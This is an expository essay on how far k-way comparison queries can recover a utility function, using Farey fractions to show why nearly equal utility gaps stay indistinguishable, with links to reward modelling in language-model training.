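# Limits on recovering a utility function from k-way comparison queries when utility gaps are nearly equal

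## Utility gaps and the two kinds of k-way comparison

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from their choices. A learning algorithm presents many pairs of options, the person picks the better one in each pair, and the algorithm uses these choices to estimate a utility function, which assigns a numerical value to each decision in each situation. The method is appealing because most people can say which of two things they prefer, but few can reliably say by how much. Its best-known use today is in training language models.

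Two different utility functions can produce the same answer to every question the learner may ask, so neither more answers nor more careful ones will separate them. *Agnostic Learning with Unknown Utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) studies what a learner can still achieve in that case. Its starting point is that standard classification theory counts all mistakes as equally bad, even though a car that misreads a stop sign has made a worse mistake than one that misreads a postbox.

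### What a mistake costs

A context x is a situation in which someone must make a decision y. The utility function u(x, y) gives the value of y in context x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhatia and colleagues assume nothing else about u, so knowing the utilities in one context doesn't help the learner with another.

Suppose each context x offers two options. The utility gap g(x) is the utility of the better option minus the utility of the worse one. It is the utility lost by choosing the wrong option, which is large at the stop sign and very small at the postbox. Adding 0.1 to the utility of both options in a context doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't change anything that matters for choosing between them.

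The learner does not decide context by context. It must choose a decision rule f, a function from contexts to decisions, out of a fixed decision class F, such as all the rules that draw a straight line through the data and decide one way on each side. Excess risk measures how well it has chosen:

err(f) = max over f′ in F of E[u(x, f′(x))] − E[u(x, f(x))]

E is the average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Excess risk is the average utility of the best rule in the class minus that of the rule the learner picked, so it is zero when the learner picks the best rule or an equally good one.

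With two options per context the formula has a simpler reading. Let cost(f) be the average of g(x) over all contexts, counting zero wherever f decides correctly. Every rule earns the utility of perfect decisions minus its cost, and the utility of perfect decisions cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

err(f) = cost(f) − min over f′ in F of cost(f′)

If some rule in the decision class is right in every context, that rule loses no utility, and the sizes of the gaps hardly matter. The learner can ask which option is better in each context it has sampled and look for a rule that agrees with the answers. If the decision class is misspecified, meaning that no rule in it is right in every context, the learner also has to know which mistakes lose little utility.

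### Three clusters and two rules

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of three clusters of contexts and two linear rules. Each rule gets one cluster wrong, so both have an error rate of 1/3, and counting mistakes alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose the clusters A, B and C lie in a row and are equally common, and the right decision is "yes" in A, "no" in B and "yes" in C. A linear rule can switch between "yes" and "no" only once along the row, so it must fail on at least one cluster. Let the gap be 0.5 throughout A, 1.0 throughout B and 0.3 throughout C. A rule that fails on only one cluster has an error rate of 1/3 whichever cluster it is, but its risk is 0.5/3 (about 0.167) for A, 1.0/3 (about 0.333) for B and 0.3/3 (0.1) for C. The best linear rule therefore fails only on C, and a learner that chooses the rule that fails only on A has an excess risk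 of about 0.067.

The learner cannot find that rule from within-context comparisons, which ask for the better of two options in a single context. The answers are "yes" in A, "no" in B and "yes" in C, and they would be the same if the gaps in A and C were swapped. One question about two contexts is enough. The learner can pick one context from A and one from C, then ask the person whether it is better overall to have the right decision in A and the wrong one in C, or the wrong decision in A and the right one in C. The first option is better exactly when the gap in A exceeds the gap in C.

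Kush Bhatia's Berkeley thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, states that with a misspecified class, all existing approaches based on learning from comparisons incur constant regret, a loss that does not shrink as answers accumulate.

### Comparing sums across contexts

The question about A and C generalizes. A k-comparison lists k contexts, x₁ to xₖ, and two sets of decisions for them, y₁ to yₖ and y′₁ to y′ₖ. The person answers whether

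u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(x₁, y′₁) + … + u(xₖ, y′ₖ)

If both sets contain the same decision for a context, that context adds the same amount to each side and doesn't affect the answer. A k-comparison can therefore also be used for any comparison over fewer than k contexts, and with k = 1 it is a within-context comparison. In each context where the decisions differ, the side with the better decision is ahead by the utility gap between them. The person is in effect adding up the gaps in favor of each side and choosing the side with the larger total. With three contexts, for example, the question can be whether one gap is larger than the other two combined.

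All this assumes that a person can put utilities from unrelated situations on one scale. That assumption is already part of the learner's goal, since excess risk averages utilities over contexts. A more serious, practical objection is that people can manage to compare two packages of decisions covering two road scenes, but few could do it with any confidence for twenty. Bhatia and colleagues present their main result as a trade-off of this kind, in which excess risk falls at a rate of order 1/k as k grows, but the questions become harder for people to answer.

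### Preference-based training of language models

In language-model training, the context is a prompt and the decision is a response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labelers indicated which responses to a given prompt they preferred. The team fitted a reward model, a learned estimate of utility, to those judgments, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that score highly on it. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, omit the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that preference training is now one of several stages; developers also train on example answers and on tasks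 whose results a program can verify. According to Lambert, reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Even when labelers record how strongly they prefer a response, developers usually keep only the direction of the preference. The standard data are therefore within-context comparisons, the case k = 1.

### Rankings that share the name

"K-wise comparison" has a different meaning in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), where a labeler ranks K responses to one prompt from best to worst. A clearer name for this is a K-item ranking. K is the number of options within a context, whereas the k in a k-comparison is the number of contexts.

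Ranking more responses does not give the three-cluster learner the information it lacked. A ranking of K responses amounts to K(K−1)/2 comparisons within one context. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the team split the rankings into such pairs for training. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, but if the answers are free of error, none of them gives any information about whether a mistake on this prompt would be worse than a mistake on another. Zhu and colleagues do prove a statistical advantage for fitting whole rankings instead of split pairs. Under a particular model of noisy answers, with a reward that is linear in known features, both methods converge on the true reward, but the whole-ranking estimate has smaller variance in large samples.

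Zhu and colleagues also remark that the K items need not share a prompt. A ranking across prompts comes closer to a k-comparison, but the labeler still places each item singly and never weighs one sum against another. Consider two utility functions for the same pair of contexts:

| | Context 1, better option | Context 1, worse option | Context 2, better option | Context 2, worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
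| First utility function | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second utility function | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both functions put the four items in the same order, so a perfect ranking of all four cannot distinguish them. Under the first function, the gaps are 0.1 in context 1 and 0.5 in context 2, so a mistake in context 2 loses more utility. Under the second, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.1, so a mistake in context 1 loses more. A single 2-comparison distinguishes the functions if it compares the better option in context 1 and the worse in context 2 with the worse option in context 1 and the better in context 2. The totals are 1.0 and 1.4 under the first function, and 1.0 and 0.5 under the second. A cross-context ranking does reveal the larger gap when both options of one context fall between the two options of the other, but a learner cannot count on this.

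### When one question is not enough

A single 2-comparison was enough to determine the best rule in the three-cluster example because the clusters were equally common. If the frequencies were instead 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, with the gaps still at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3, failing on A would reduce expected utility by 0.10 and failing on C would reduce it by 0.15, so the best rule would fail on A. If the gap in A then rose from 0.5 to 0.9, failing on A would reduce expected utility by 0.18, and the best rule would fail on C instead.

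The change does not affect the answer to any 2-comparison. The gap in B is still the largest and the gap in C still the smallest, and 2-comparisons can reveal only that order here. A learner limited to them has to pick a rule without knowing which case it is in. It may lose 0.05 if it gives up C, or 0.03 if it gives up A.

A 3-comparison of one context from A against two from C would distinguish the two cases. The gap in A is smaller than the two gaps in C combined in the first case (0.5 against 0.6) and larger in the second (0.9 against 0.6). But this works only because the two cases are far apart. Since C is 2.5 times as common as A, the choice of rule depends on whether the gap in A is more than 2.5 times the gap in C. Testing that ratio directly requires comparing two contexts from A with five from C, so k = 7. If the critical ratio were 2.51, the direct test would need 351 contexts.

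### Nearly equal gaps and near ties

A special case of this difficulty arises when two contexts have nearly equal gaps, meaning that the ratio of their gaps is close to 1. A near tie, by contrast, is a single context whose gap is close to zero. Gaps of 0.80 and 0.79 are nearly equal, but neither context is a near tie. A mistake in either would be serious, and most people would see at once which option was right. Gaps of 0.001 and 0.002 belong to two near ties, but they are not nearly equal because one is twice the other.

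Near ties mainly cause trouble when people answer with some error, since they may pick the wrong option. If answers are error-free, one within-context comparison resolves a near tie, and a learner that still gets it wrong loses almost nothing. Nearly equal gaps are troublesome even when every answer is perfect. Suppose cluster C is 2 percent more common than cluster A. The learner must then find out whether the gap in A exceeds the gap in C by more than 2 percent, and knowing only that the gap in A is larger is not enough. The direct test compares 50 contexts from A with 51 from C. Choosing wrongly in such a close case does little harm, but if people can handle only two or three contexts at a time, the learner may also fail to resolve ratios that are much less close.

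The main obstacle is the form of the questions, not the number of contexts sampled. Bhatia and colleagues show that a learner that can estimate the utilities on its sampled contexts can choose a rule that also does well on new ones. But for any fixed k, there are sets of utility functions, called indistinguishability classes, whose members produce the same answer to every permitted question. The problem is to determine what even unlimited, error-free answers cannot reveal about the gaps, and how much expected utility a learner must lose because it has to choose a rule without that information.

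## Which utility functions give the same answers

Suppose a person has the utility function u* and answers every k-comparison correctly. The indistinguishability class of u* is the set of utility functions with values between 0 and 1 that would produce the same answers. Bhatia and colleagues base their definition of minimax risk on this set. For each k, every such bounded function belongs to exactly one class. The learner can identify the class of u* by asking every k-comparison, but cannot tell which function in the class is u*.

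The classes shrink or stay the same as k grows. A (k + 1)-comparison can also serve as a k-comparison, so a function that matches u* on all (k + 1)-comparisons also matches it on all k-comparisons. If there are only two contexts and their gaps are exactly equal, 2-comparisons already show the tie, so increasing k makes no difference. But no fixed k is enough for every utility function, because finer differences in the ratio of two gaps require larger comparisons to detect, as in the three-cluster example.

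### Cells in the space of gaps

With two options per context, the learner can use within-context comparisons to find the better option in each. Any larger question is then a question about gaps. For each context x, count the times the question has the better decision on the left and the worse one on the right, and subtract the times it has them the other way round. Call the result c(x). If the question involves n different contexts, the left-hand total is at least as large as the right-hand total exactly when

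c(x₁)g(x₁) + … + c(xₙ)g(xₙ) ≥ 0

The coefficients are whole numbers, and their absolute values add up to at most k because the question has only k places. The learner can build a question for any whole-number coefficients within that limit because it may list the same context several times. It can detect a tie by also asking the question with the two sides swapped, so the answers show whether the sum is positive, negative or zero.

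The gaps in n contexts are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube. Each set of coefficients defines a hyperplane through the origin, where the sum is zero, and the answer shows which side the point is on. The hyperplanes for a given k cut the cube into cells. Two utility functions with the same better options are in the same indistinguishability class exactly when their gaps lie in the same cell. If some answer is a tie, the cell is part of a hyperplane. Every cell is convex, so the average of two utility functions in the same class is also in that class.

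Here are the gaps of two utility functions, u and v, for three kinds of road sign:

| | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign | Parking sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| v | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

No 3-comparison can distinguish u from v. Under both, the stop-sign gap is larger than the other two combined but smaller than twice the speed-limit gap, and the speed-limit gap is smaller than twice the parking gap. Those three facts determine the answer to every 3-comparison, but they only restrict the speed-limit gap to between 1/2 and 2/3 of the stop-sign gap, and the parking gap to between 1/4 and 1/2 of it. A 4-comparison of one stop sign with three parking signs distinguishes the functions, because three parking gaps add up to less than the stop-sign gap under u (0.84) and more than it under v (1.20). So if parking signs are three times as common as stop signs, a rule that misreads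 only parking signs is better than one that misreads only stop signs under u, but worse under v.

The number of cells grows quickly with k. For three contexts with known better options and no ties, there is one cell at k = 1, six at k = 2 (one for each order of the gaps), and 42 at k = 3. Each order splits into seven cells at k = 3 because 3-comparisons also test whether the largest gap exceeds twice the middle one, twice the smallest, or the sum of the other two, and whether the middle gap exceeds twice the smallest. Only seven of the 16 combinations of answers to these four yes-or-no questions are possible. For example, if the largest gap is less than twice the smallest, the other three answers must be "no".

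A closely related problem in economics shows the same growth. Conder, Marshall and Slinko, in *Rankings of Multisets and Discrete Cones*, study how a person might rank bundles of k items, with repeats allowed, when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' utilities. Their bundles may contain any items, whereas the two sides of a k-comparison must cover the same contexts, but both problems concern which whole-number vectors lie on one side of a hyperplane. For five items in a fixed order of preference, they find that utilities can produce 114 tie-free rankings of two-item bundles and 6,588 of three-item bundles.

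They also show that a ranking can look coherent and still fit no utility function. Number four items from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and suppose a person prefers

- {1, 3} to {2, 2}
- {2, 3} to {1, 4}
- {2, 4} to {3, 3}

The preferred bundles contain one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4 in total, and so do the rejected bundles. If the value of a bundle were the sum of its items' values, the same total would have to be larger than itself. An error-free person with a utility function u* never gives such answers, since u* fits every answer they give. Real people might, and then no candidate utility function would fit their answers.

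### What no comparison can determine

Multiplying every gap by the same positive constant changes no answer, because it multiplies the whole sum in the inequality above by that constant and leaves its sign unchanged. The best decision rule also stays the same, since every rule's loss is multiplied by the same constant. Excess risk, however, scales with the constant. Gaps of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.28 lead to the same choice of rule as gaps of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.028, but a wrong choice loses ten times as much utility with the larger gaps. The learner can therefore pick the best rule without the overall scale, but it can't determine how much utility a wrong choice would lose. Only the assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 limits that loss.

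At k = 1, only one coefficient can be nonzero, and it must be 1 or −1, so each answer identifies only the better option in one context. The ratio between any two gaps can be any positive number. The answers would be the same whether a parking sign mattered a thousand times less than a stop sign or a thousand times more.

With no limit on k, the learner can determine every ratio between positive gaps. Between any two different ratios there is a fraction b/a, and comparing a copies of one context with b copies of the other shows on which side of b/a the true ratio lies. For the stop and parking signs, the parking gap is about 0.31 of the stop-sign gap under u and 0.44 under v. The fraction 1/3 lies between these, so comparing three parking signs with one stop sign was enough to tell u from v. The overall scale and each context's baseline stay undetermined for any k. The baseline is a constant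 added to all of a context's options, so it cancels out of every gap.

Bhatia and colleagues also consider an "∞-comparison", in which the person says which of two decision rules has the higher average utility over all contexts. This finds the best rule in the class directly, without the learner having to work out every gap ratio. But the person has to judge each rule's performance across all contexts. Bhatia and colleagues point out that even for a small image-classification task, this would mean weighing a million predictions at once.

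### Lotteries with coarse probabilities

Decision theorists have long measured utility using lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function with this property differs only in its scale and zero point.

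Dividing both totals by k turns a k-comparison into a comparison of lotteries. Each total becomes the expected utility of drawing one of the k listed contexts at random and taking the decision given for it. With one stop sign and two parking signs, for example, the driver has a 1/3 chance of meeting the stop sign and a 2/3 chance of meeting a parking sign, and the person must say which kind of mistake they would rather risk. Bhatia and colleagues therefore describe someone limited to k-comparisons as able to compare only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k. Stating the probabilities in the question may also be more practical than listing the same context many times.

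Both lotteries in such a pair give each context the same probability, which von Neumann and Morgenstern do not require. In their setting, a person could also say whether they would rather misread a stop sign or correctly read a parking sign. Such answers would determine how the baselines of different contexts compare. The learner doesn't need this information because it chooses decisions, not contexts.

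The von Neumann–Morgenstern completeness axiom requires a person to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Someone who can't think in steps finer than 1/k does not satisfy it. Hill (2016) describes the traditional approach to such incomplete preferences, which drops completeness, keeps the other axioms and replaces the single function in the model with a set of functions. In the benchmark version, the person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set supports that preference.

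An indistinguishability class can serve as this set. Take the class that contains u and v at k = 3, and consider two 4-comparisons. The first compares a stop sign with a speed-limit sign and two parking signs. Every function in the class gives the same answer, because the stop-sign gap is less than two speed-limit gaps and a speed-limit gap is less than two parking gaps. The stop-sign gap is therefore less than the other three gaps combined. The second compares a stop sign with three parking signs, and here u and v give opposite answers. A person limited to 3-comparisons thus has an implied preference in the first comparison but not in the second.

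The parallel is inexact because Bhatia and colleagues assume that u* exists and determines how good a rule is, even where the person can't answer questions about it. On the incomplete-preference view, there may be no further fact about what the person prefers. Excess risk would then have no single value, although the learner could still search for rules that do well under every function in the set.

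Kaneko's *Expected Utility Theory with Probability Grids and Preference Formation* also models the limit on precision directly, by allowing only probabilities with a limited number of digits. One decimal digit gives steps of 1/10, the same grid as k = 10. When the limit is tight, many pairs of lotteries become incomparable.

### Rankings within one context

Error-free K-item rankings do not determine the utility gaps between options, even within a single context. Let φ be any strictly increasing function from [0, 1] to itself, and replace each utility u(x, y) in context x with φ(u(x, y)). The options stay in the same order, so every ranking stays the same, however many options it includes. The learner could apply a different φ in each context without changing any answer.

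Suppose a prompt has four responses with utilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Choosing the second-best response instead of the best loses 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 lost by choosing the worst instead of the third-best. Squaring the utilities gives 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01. The ranking is the same, but the losses are now 0.45 and 0.24, so the first mistake is now the worse one.

A single 2-comparison can distinguish the original utilities from their squares. The learner lists the prompt twice and asks whether the best and worst responses together are worth more than the two in the middle. The answer is no for the original utilities (1.0 against 1.1) and yes for the squares (0.82 against 0.61).

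### Reward functions in sequential problems

The same question arises for an agent that takes a series of actions. A reward function assigns a value to each transition between states. The return of a trajectory, a whole course of behavior, is the sum of its rewards, each discounted by a factor of γ for every step into the future. Researchers often learn the reward function from people's comparisons of trajectories.

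Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together reward functions that produce the same data, even in unlimited quantity, and call this grouping an invariance partition. For k-comparisons, the groups are the indistinguishability classes. They also give a test of whether the remaining ambiguity matters. A data source is sufficient for a task if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that task. In the problem Bhatia and colleagues study, the result is the best rule in the decision class.

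Comparisons between lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Skalse and colleagues show exactly which changes to the reward function leave these comparisons unchanged. One can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, change the reward for transitions the agent can never reach, or give each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state. If all possible starting states have the same Φ, every return changes by the same amount and no preference changes, much as when the baseline in a context changes.

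Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments, which can start anywhere and have any finite length, may determine much less. They never determine the overall scale or the rewards for impossible transitions. They always determine the order of the rewards for possible transitions, and whether each one is positive, zero or negative, because the person can compare a single step with an empty fragment. Whether they determine more depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where a₁ has reward 1 and a₂ has reward 1 + γ. Taking a₁ twice has the same return as taking a₂ once, and that tie fixes the ratio of the rewards. (The final equation of the printed proof swaps the two rewards.) For comparisons of complete trajectories from a starting state, Skalse and colleagues identify only some of the changes to the rewards that leave the answers the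 same.

In other environments, no fragment contains the sum that the learner needs. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action, which leads to a small payoff r one step later, or a gamble, which leads with equal probability to a payoff of 1 or to nothing. All other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9. The only possible returns are 0, 0.9r, r, 0.9 and 1, and their order is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.4. Every comparison of fragments therefore has the same answer in both cases, even though the safe action is better than the gamble when r is 0.6 and worse when r is 0.4. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons can fail in this way in environments with chance events, because the agent must weigh payoffs by their probabilities, which requires knowing more than their order. Asking the person to choose between r for certain and an even chance of 1 would distinguish the two cases. So would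 a 3-comparison that set two payoffs of r against one payoff of 1, but no fragment in this environment adds r to itself.

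## Why nearly equal gaps cannot be separated

Suppose a decision rule must misread either stop signs or yield signs, and the utility gaps for the two errors are within a few percent of each other. Which sign the rule should misread depends on how common each sign is and on the ratio of the gaps. When the gaps are this close, comparisons between the two signs can show which gap is larger, but they give little information about how much larger it is.

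The two contexts, x₁ and x₂, have positive gaps g₁ and g₂, with g₁ ≥ g₂. The ratio of the gaps, r = g₂/g₁, is therefore at most 1. The learner already knows which option is better in each context.

### The lemma and its proof

Bhatia and colleagues prove the basic limit as a step towards their lower bound on excess risk. Their Lemma 3 applies to two utility functions that assign the same gap to x₁. Under both, the gap at x₂ is at least (1 − 1/k) times the gap at x₁ and no larger than it. No k-comparison using only x₁ and x₂ can then distinguish the two functions. With k = 5, for example, a learner could not determine from such comparisons whether the gap at x₂ is 81 percent or 99 percent of the gap at x₁.

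The proof uses the fact that each answer depends only on the sign of a sum of gaps with integer coefficients. If the coefficients of g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, or one of them is zero, the answer is the same for every positive g₁ and g₂. Otherwise, the person must say whether it is better to be right in a copies of x₁ or in b copies of x₂, where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ k.

Being right in the copies of x₁ is worth more exactly when a·g₁ > b·g₂, or equivalently r < a/b, so the question tests whether r is below a/b. It can distinguish two utility functions with different ratios only if a/b lies between those ratios or equals one of them.

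No available fraction lies between 1 − 1/k and 1. If a/b is less than 1, then a is at most b − 1, so a/b is at most 1 − 1/b. Since a takes up at least one of the k places, b is at most k − 1. The fraction is therefore at most 1 − 1/(k − 1), which is below 1 − 1/k. Fractions of 1 or more cannot separate ratios below 1, which all lie below them. All ratios from 1 − 1/k up to 1 therefore produce the same answers, except a ratio of exactly 1, where the gaps are equal.

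The published proof is shorter but contains two slips. It swaps the two utility functions' answers, and it relies on the claim that a/b cannot reach 1 − 1/k when a + b = k, which is false when a/b is 1 or more. The argument needs only the weaker fact that no such fraction lies between 1 − 1/k and 1. The lemma also holds even if the two functions disagree on the size of g₁, since only the ratio affects the answers.

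Lemma 3 covers questions about these two contexts alone. A third context with a small gap can sometimes tip the balance and reveal more.

### How far the interval really extends

The interval in the lemma is only part of the indistinguishability class. Bhatia and colleagues do not work out the class's endpoints, but simple arithmetic gives them. The lower endpoint is the largest fraction a/b below 1 that fits into k places.

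For a given b, the fraction closest to 1 is (b − 1)/b, and it moves closer to 1 as b grows. This question takes up 2b − 1 places, so b can be at most (k + 1)/2. A larger b would leave too few places for x₁ and push the fraction down again. The best test is therefore:

- for odd k, (k − 1)/2 copies of x₁ against (k + 1)/2 copies of x₂, which tests the ratio 1 − 2/(k + 1)
- for even k, k/2 − 1 copies of x₁ against k/2 copies of x₂, which tests the ratio 1 − 2/k

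Every ratio strictly between that value and 1 belongs to the same class. The class is exactly twice as wide as the interval in the lemma for even k, and nearly twice as wide for large odd k. The lemma is correct for ratios below 1, but the learner can find out even less than it implies.

Increasing k from an odd number to the next even one doesn't help here. With k = 5, the sharpest test compares two copies of x₁ with three of x₂. The next sharper test compares three copies with four, which takes seven places, so k = 6 allows no sharper test than k = 5. To narrow the class to a width of 0.1, the learner needs to compare nine copies with ten, which requires k = 19.

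When k is even, the best test leaves one place unused, which the learner can fill with any context that has the same decision on both sides. Bhatia and colleagues consider only questions with a + b = k in their proof, which would leave out this test. With k = 10, the best such question with a ratio below 1 sets four copies against six, for a ratio of 2/3. Using one place as padding allows four against five, for a ratio of 4/5.

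### Farey fractions

The thresholds for r have a simpler pattern on another scale. Let t be the gap at x₂ as a share of the two gaps combined:

t = g₂/(g₁ + g₂) = r/(1 + r)

As r rises from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1/2, and when r is above 1, t lies between 1/2 and 1. The condition r < a/b becomes t < a/(a + b). Since a + b is at most k, the thresholds for t are all the fractions between 0 and 1 whose denominator is at most k. These fractions, together with 0 and 1 and listed in increasing order, form the Farey sequence of order k.

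The learner can test each of these fractions p/q by comparing p copies of x₁ with q − p copies of x₂, which takes q places. Therefore, two utility functions that agree on which options are better give the same answers to every k-comparison of x₁ and x₂ exactly when their values of t lie between the same two neighboring Farey fractions or both equal the same Farey fraction.

The value t can also be interpreted in terms of lotteries. Suppose the person will meet either x₁ or x₂ and must choose in advance which one to get right. If the chance of meeting x₁ is t, the expected losses are equal, since t·g₁ = (1 − t)·g₂. If the chance is higher than t, it is better to be right at x₁. A k-comparison offers the person this choice with an a/(a + b) chance of meeting x₁. When the gaps are nearly equal, the break-even chance is close to one half. To measure it, the learner would need to offer odds close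 to but not exactly even, and a small k allows few of these. The closest that k = 5 allows are 2 in 5 and 3 in 5.

### The case k = 5

From 0 to 1/2, the Farey sequence of order 5 is

0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 1/2

The upper half of the sequence mirrors the lower half, since subtracting any fraction in the sequence from 1 gives another. The five fractions from 1/5 to 1/2 correspond to gap ratios of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. These are the only thresholds for ratios up to 1, and they divide unequal gaps into five classes. The table gives utility in hundredths, so the largest possible gap is 100.

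| Ratio r | Share t | Width in r | Width in t | Two pairs of gaps that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 100 and 1; 100 and 24 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 1/5 to 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 100 and 26; 100 and 33 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 100 and 34; 100 and 49 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/5 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 100 and 51; 100 and 66 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 2/5 to 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 100 and 67; 100 and 99 |

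Suppose a stop sign has a gap of 100 and a yield sign has a gap of either 70 or 95. One stop sign outweighs one yield sign in both cases. Two yield signs outweigh one stop sign, with a total of 140 or 190 against 100, and adding a third or fourth only widens the difference. When yield signs outnumber stop signs, the closest comparison is three yield signs against two stop signs, where the yield signs still have the larger total, at 210 or 285 against 200. When there are at least as many stop signs as yield signs, the stop signs always have the larger total.

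No other question about the two signs fits into five places. A person for whom the yield sign matters 70 percent as much as the stop sign therefore gives the same answers as one for whom it matters 95 percent as much. Lemma 3 does not cover this pair, because for k = 5 its interval starts at 80 percent. Seven places are enough to separate the two cases, because a question can then compare three stop signs, which total 300, with four yield signs, which total 280 in the first case and 380 in the second.

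The same arithmetic gives the classes for other values of k:

| k | Thresholds for r below 1 | Classes with r below 1 | Class just below r = 1 | Width of that class | Width of the interval in Lemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 5 | 2/3 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 15 fractions, from 1/9 to 4/5 | 16 | 4/5 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

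With k = 2, the learner finds out only which gap is larger, so gaps of 100 and 1 look the same as gaps of 100 and 99. With k = 10, the learner can distinguish 16 ranges of unequal gaps, but one of those ranges covers a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1.

### Why ratios near 1 are a bad case

The thresholds become dense quickly as k grows, but they are spread very unevenly. The Farey fractions of order k divide the range of t from 0 to 1 into Φ(k) = φ(1) + … + φ(k) intervals, where Euler's totient function φ(h) counts the whole numbers from 1 to h that have no common factor with h other than 1. For large k, Φ(k) is close to 3k²/π², so the average interval width is about π²/(3k²), and doubling k cuts it to roughly a quarter.

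Doubling k only roughly halves the width of the interval between 1/2 and the nearest other threshold. A threshold a/(a + b) differs from 1/2 by |a − b|/(2(a + b)). When a and b differ, the numerator is at least 1 and the denominator is at most 2k, so the threshold is at least 1/(2k) away from 1/2. The nearest one is exactly 1/(2k) away for odd k and 1/(2(k − 1)) away for even k.

For k = 10, the interval just below t = 1/2 is 1/18 wide (about 0.056), while the average is 1/32 (about 0.031). For k = 100, there are 3,044 intervals with an average width of about 0.00033, but the one just below 1/2 is about 0.0051 wide, or 15 times the average. If a person could compare a hundred situations at once, the learner could measure most ratios very finely but still couldn't distinguish gaps of 100 and 98.1 from gaps of 100 and 99.9.

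The cause is that 1/2 has a small denominator. Neighboring Farey fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by 1/(qq′). If both denominators are close to k, the interval between the fractions is about 1/k² wide. Next to 1/2, one of the denominators is 2, so the interval is at least 1/(2k) wide. The intervals on either side of 1/3, which corresponds to one gap being half the other, are also wide, at about 1/(3k) each when k is large. A learner that has found one gap to be slightly more than half the other will therefore have trouble determining how much more, though slightly less trouble than when the gaps are nearly equal.

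The classes at the two ends of the scale are wider still, because 0 and 1 have the smallest denominator, 1. The class nearest t = 0 runs from 0 to 1/k, about twice the width of the class just below 1/2. It contains every case in which the gap at x₂ is less than 1/(k − 1) of the gap at x₁. With k = 10, the learner can't tell whether a mistake at x₂ loses a tenth as much utility as one at x₁ or a millionth as much.

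On the scale of r, however, the order is reversed. For k of 4 or more, the class nearest zero has a width of 1/(k − 1), while the class just below 1 has a width of 2/(k + 1) or 2/k and is the widest class with r below 1. Suppose the larger gap is 100. Confusing a ratio of a tenth with a ratio of a millionth means misjudging the smaller gap by about 10, even though the ratios differ by a factor of 100,000. Confusing a smaller gap of 81 with one of 99 means misjudging it by 18. Excess risk depends on the difference in utility, so near-equality is the more harmful case when x₁ and x₂ are about equally common.

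When k = 10, a ratio between 3/4 and 4/5 lies in a class 0.05 wide, but a ratio just above 4/5 lies in a class 0.2 wide. The learner can therefore measure the gap at x₂ four times as precisely when that gap is 78 percent of the gap at x₁ as when it is 82 percent.

### The same result for bundles of goods

Economists found the Farey pattern in a related problem, the ranking of bundles of items. Conder and colleagues study this problem for any number of items, and *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, by Sertel and Slinko, solves it for three. Suppose the best item has a utility of 1, the middle item γ and the worst 0, and each bundle contains k items, with repeats allowed. Sertel and Slinko prove that two values of γ produce the same tie-free ranking exactly when they lie between the same neighboring fractions in the Farey sequence of order k. If γ equals one of the sequence's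 fractions between 0 and 1, some bundles are tied.

The paper doesn't discuss utility gaps or comparisons across contexts, but its theorem carries over. In a bundle of middle items, replacing one with the best item gains 1 − γ, and replacing one with the worst item loses γ. Upgrading a items and downgrading b items therefore improves the bundle exactly when a(1 − γ) > bγ. This is the test a·g₁ > b·g₂ with g₁ = 1 − γ and g₂ = γ. These two gaps add up to 1, so γ is the same quantity as t. The size limit is also the same, since the a + b replaced items must fit into a bundle of k.

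The theorem also gives the number of classes. Sertel and Slinko count Φ(k) rankings without ties and 2Φ(k) − 1 in total, or 10 and 19 for k = 5. The 10 classes without ties are five with r below 1 and five with r above 1. The other nine are exact ratios from 1/4 to 4, each of which forms its own class. The average width comes from the estimate 3k²/π² for Φ(k), which Sertel and Slinko attribute to Franz Mertens.

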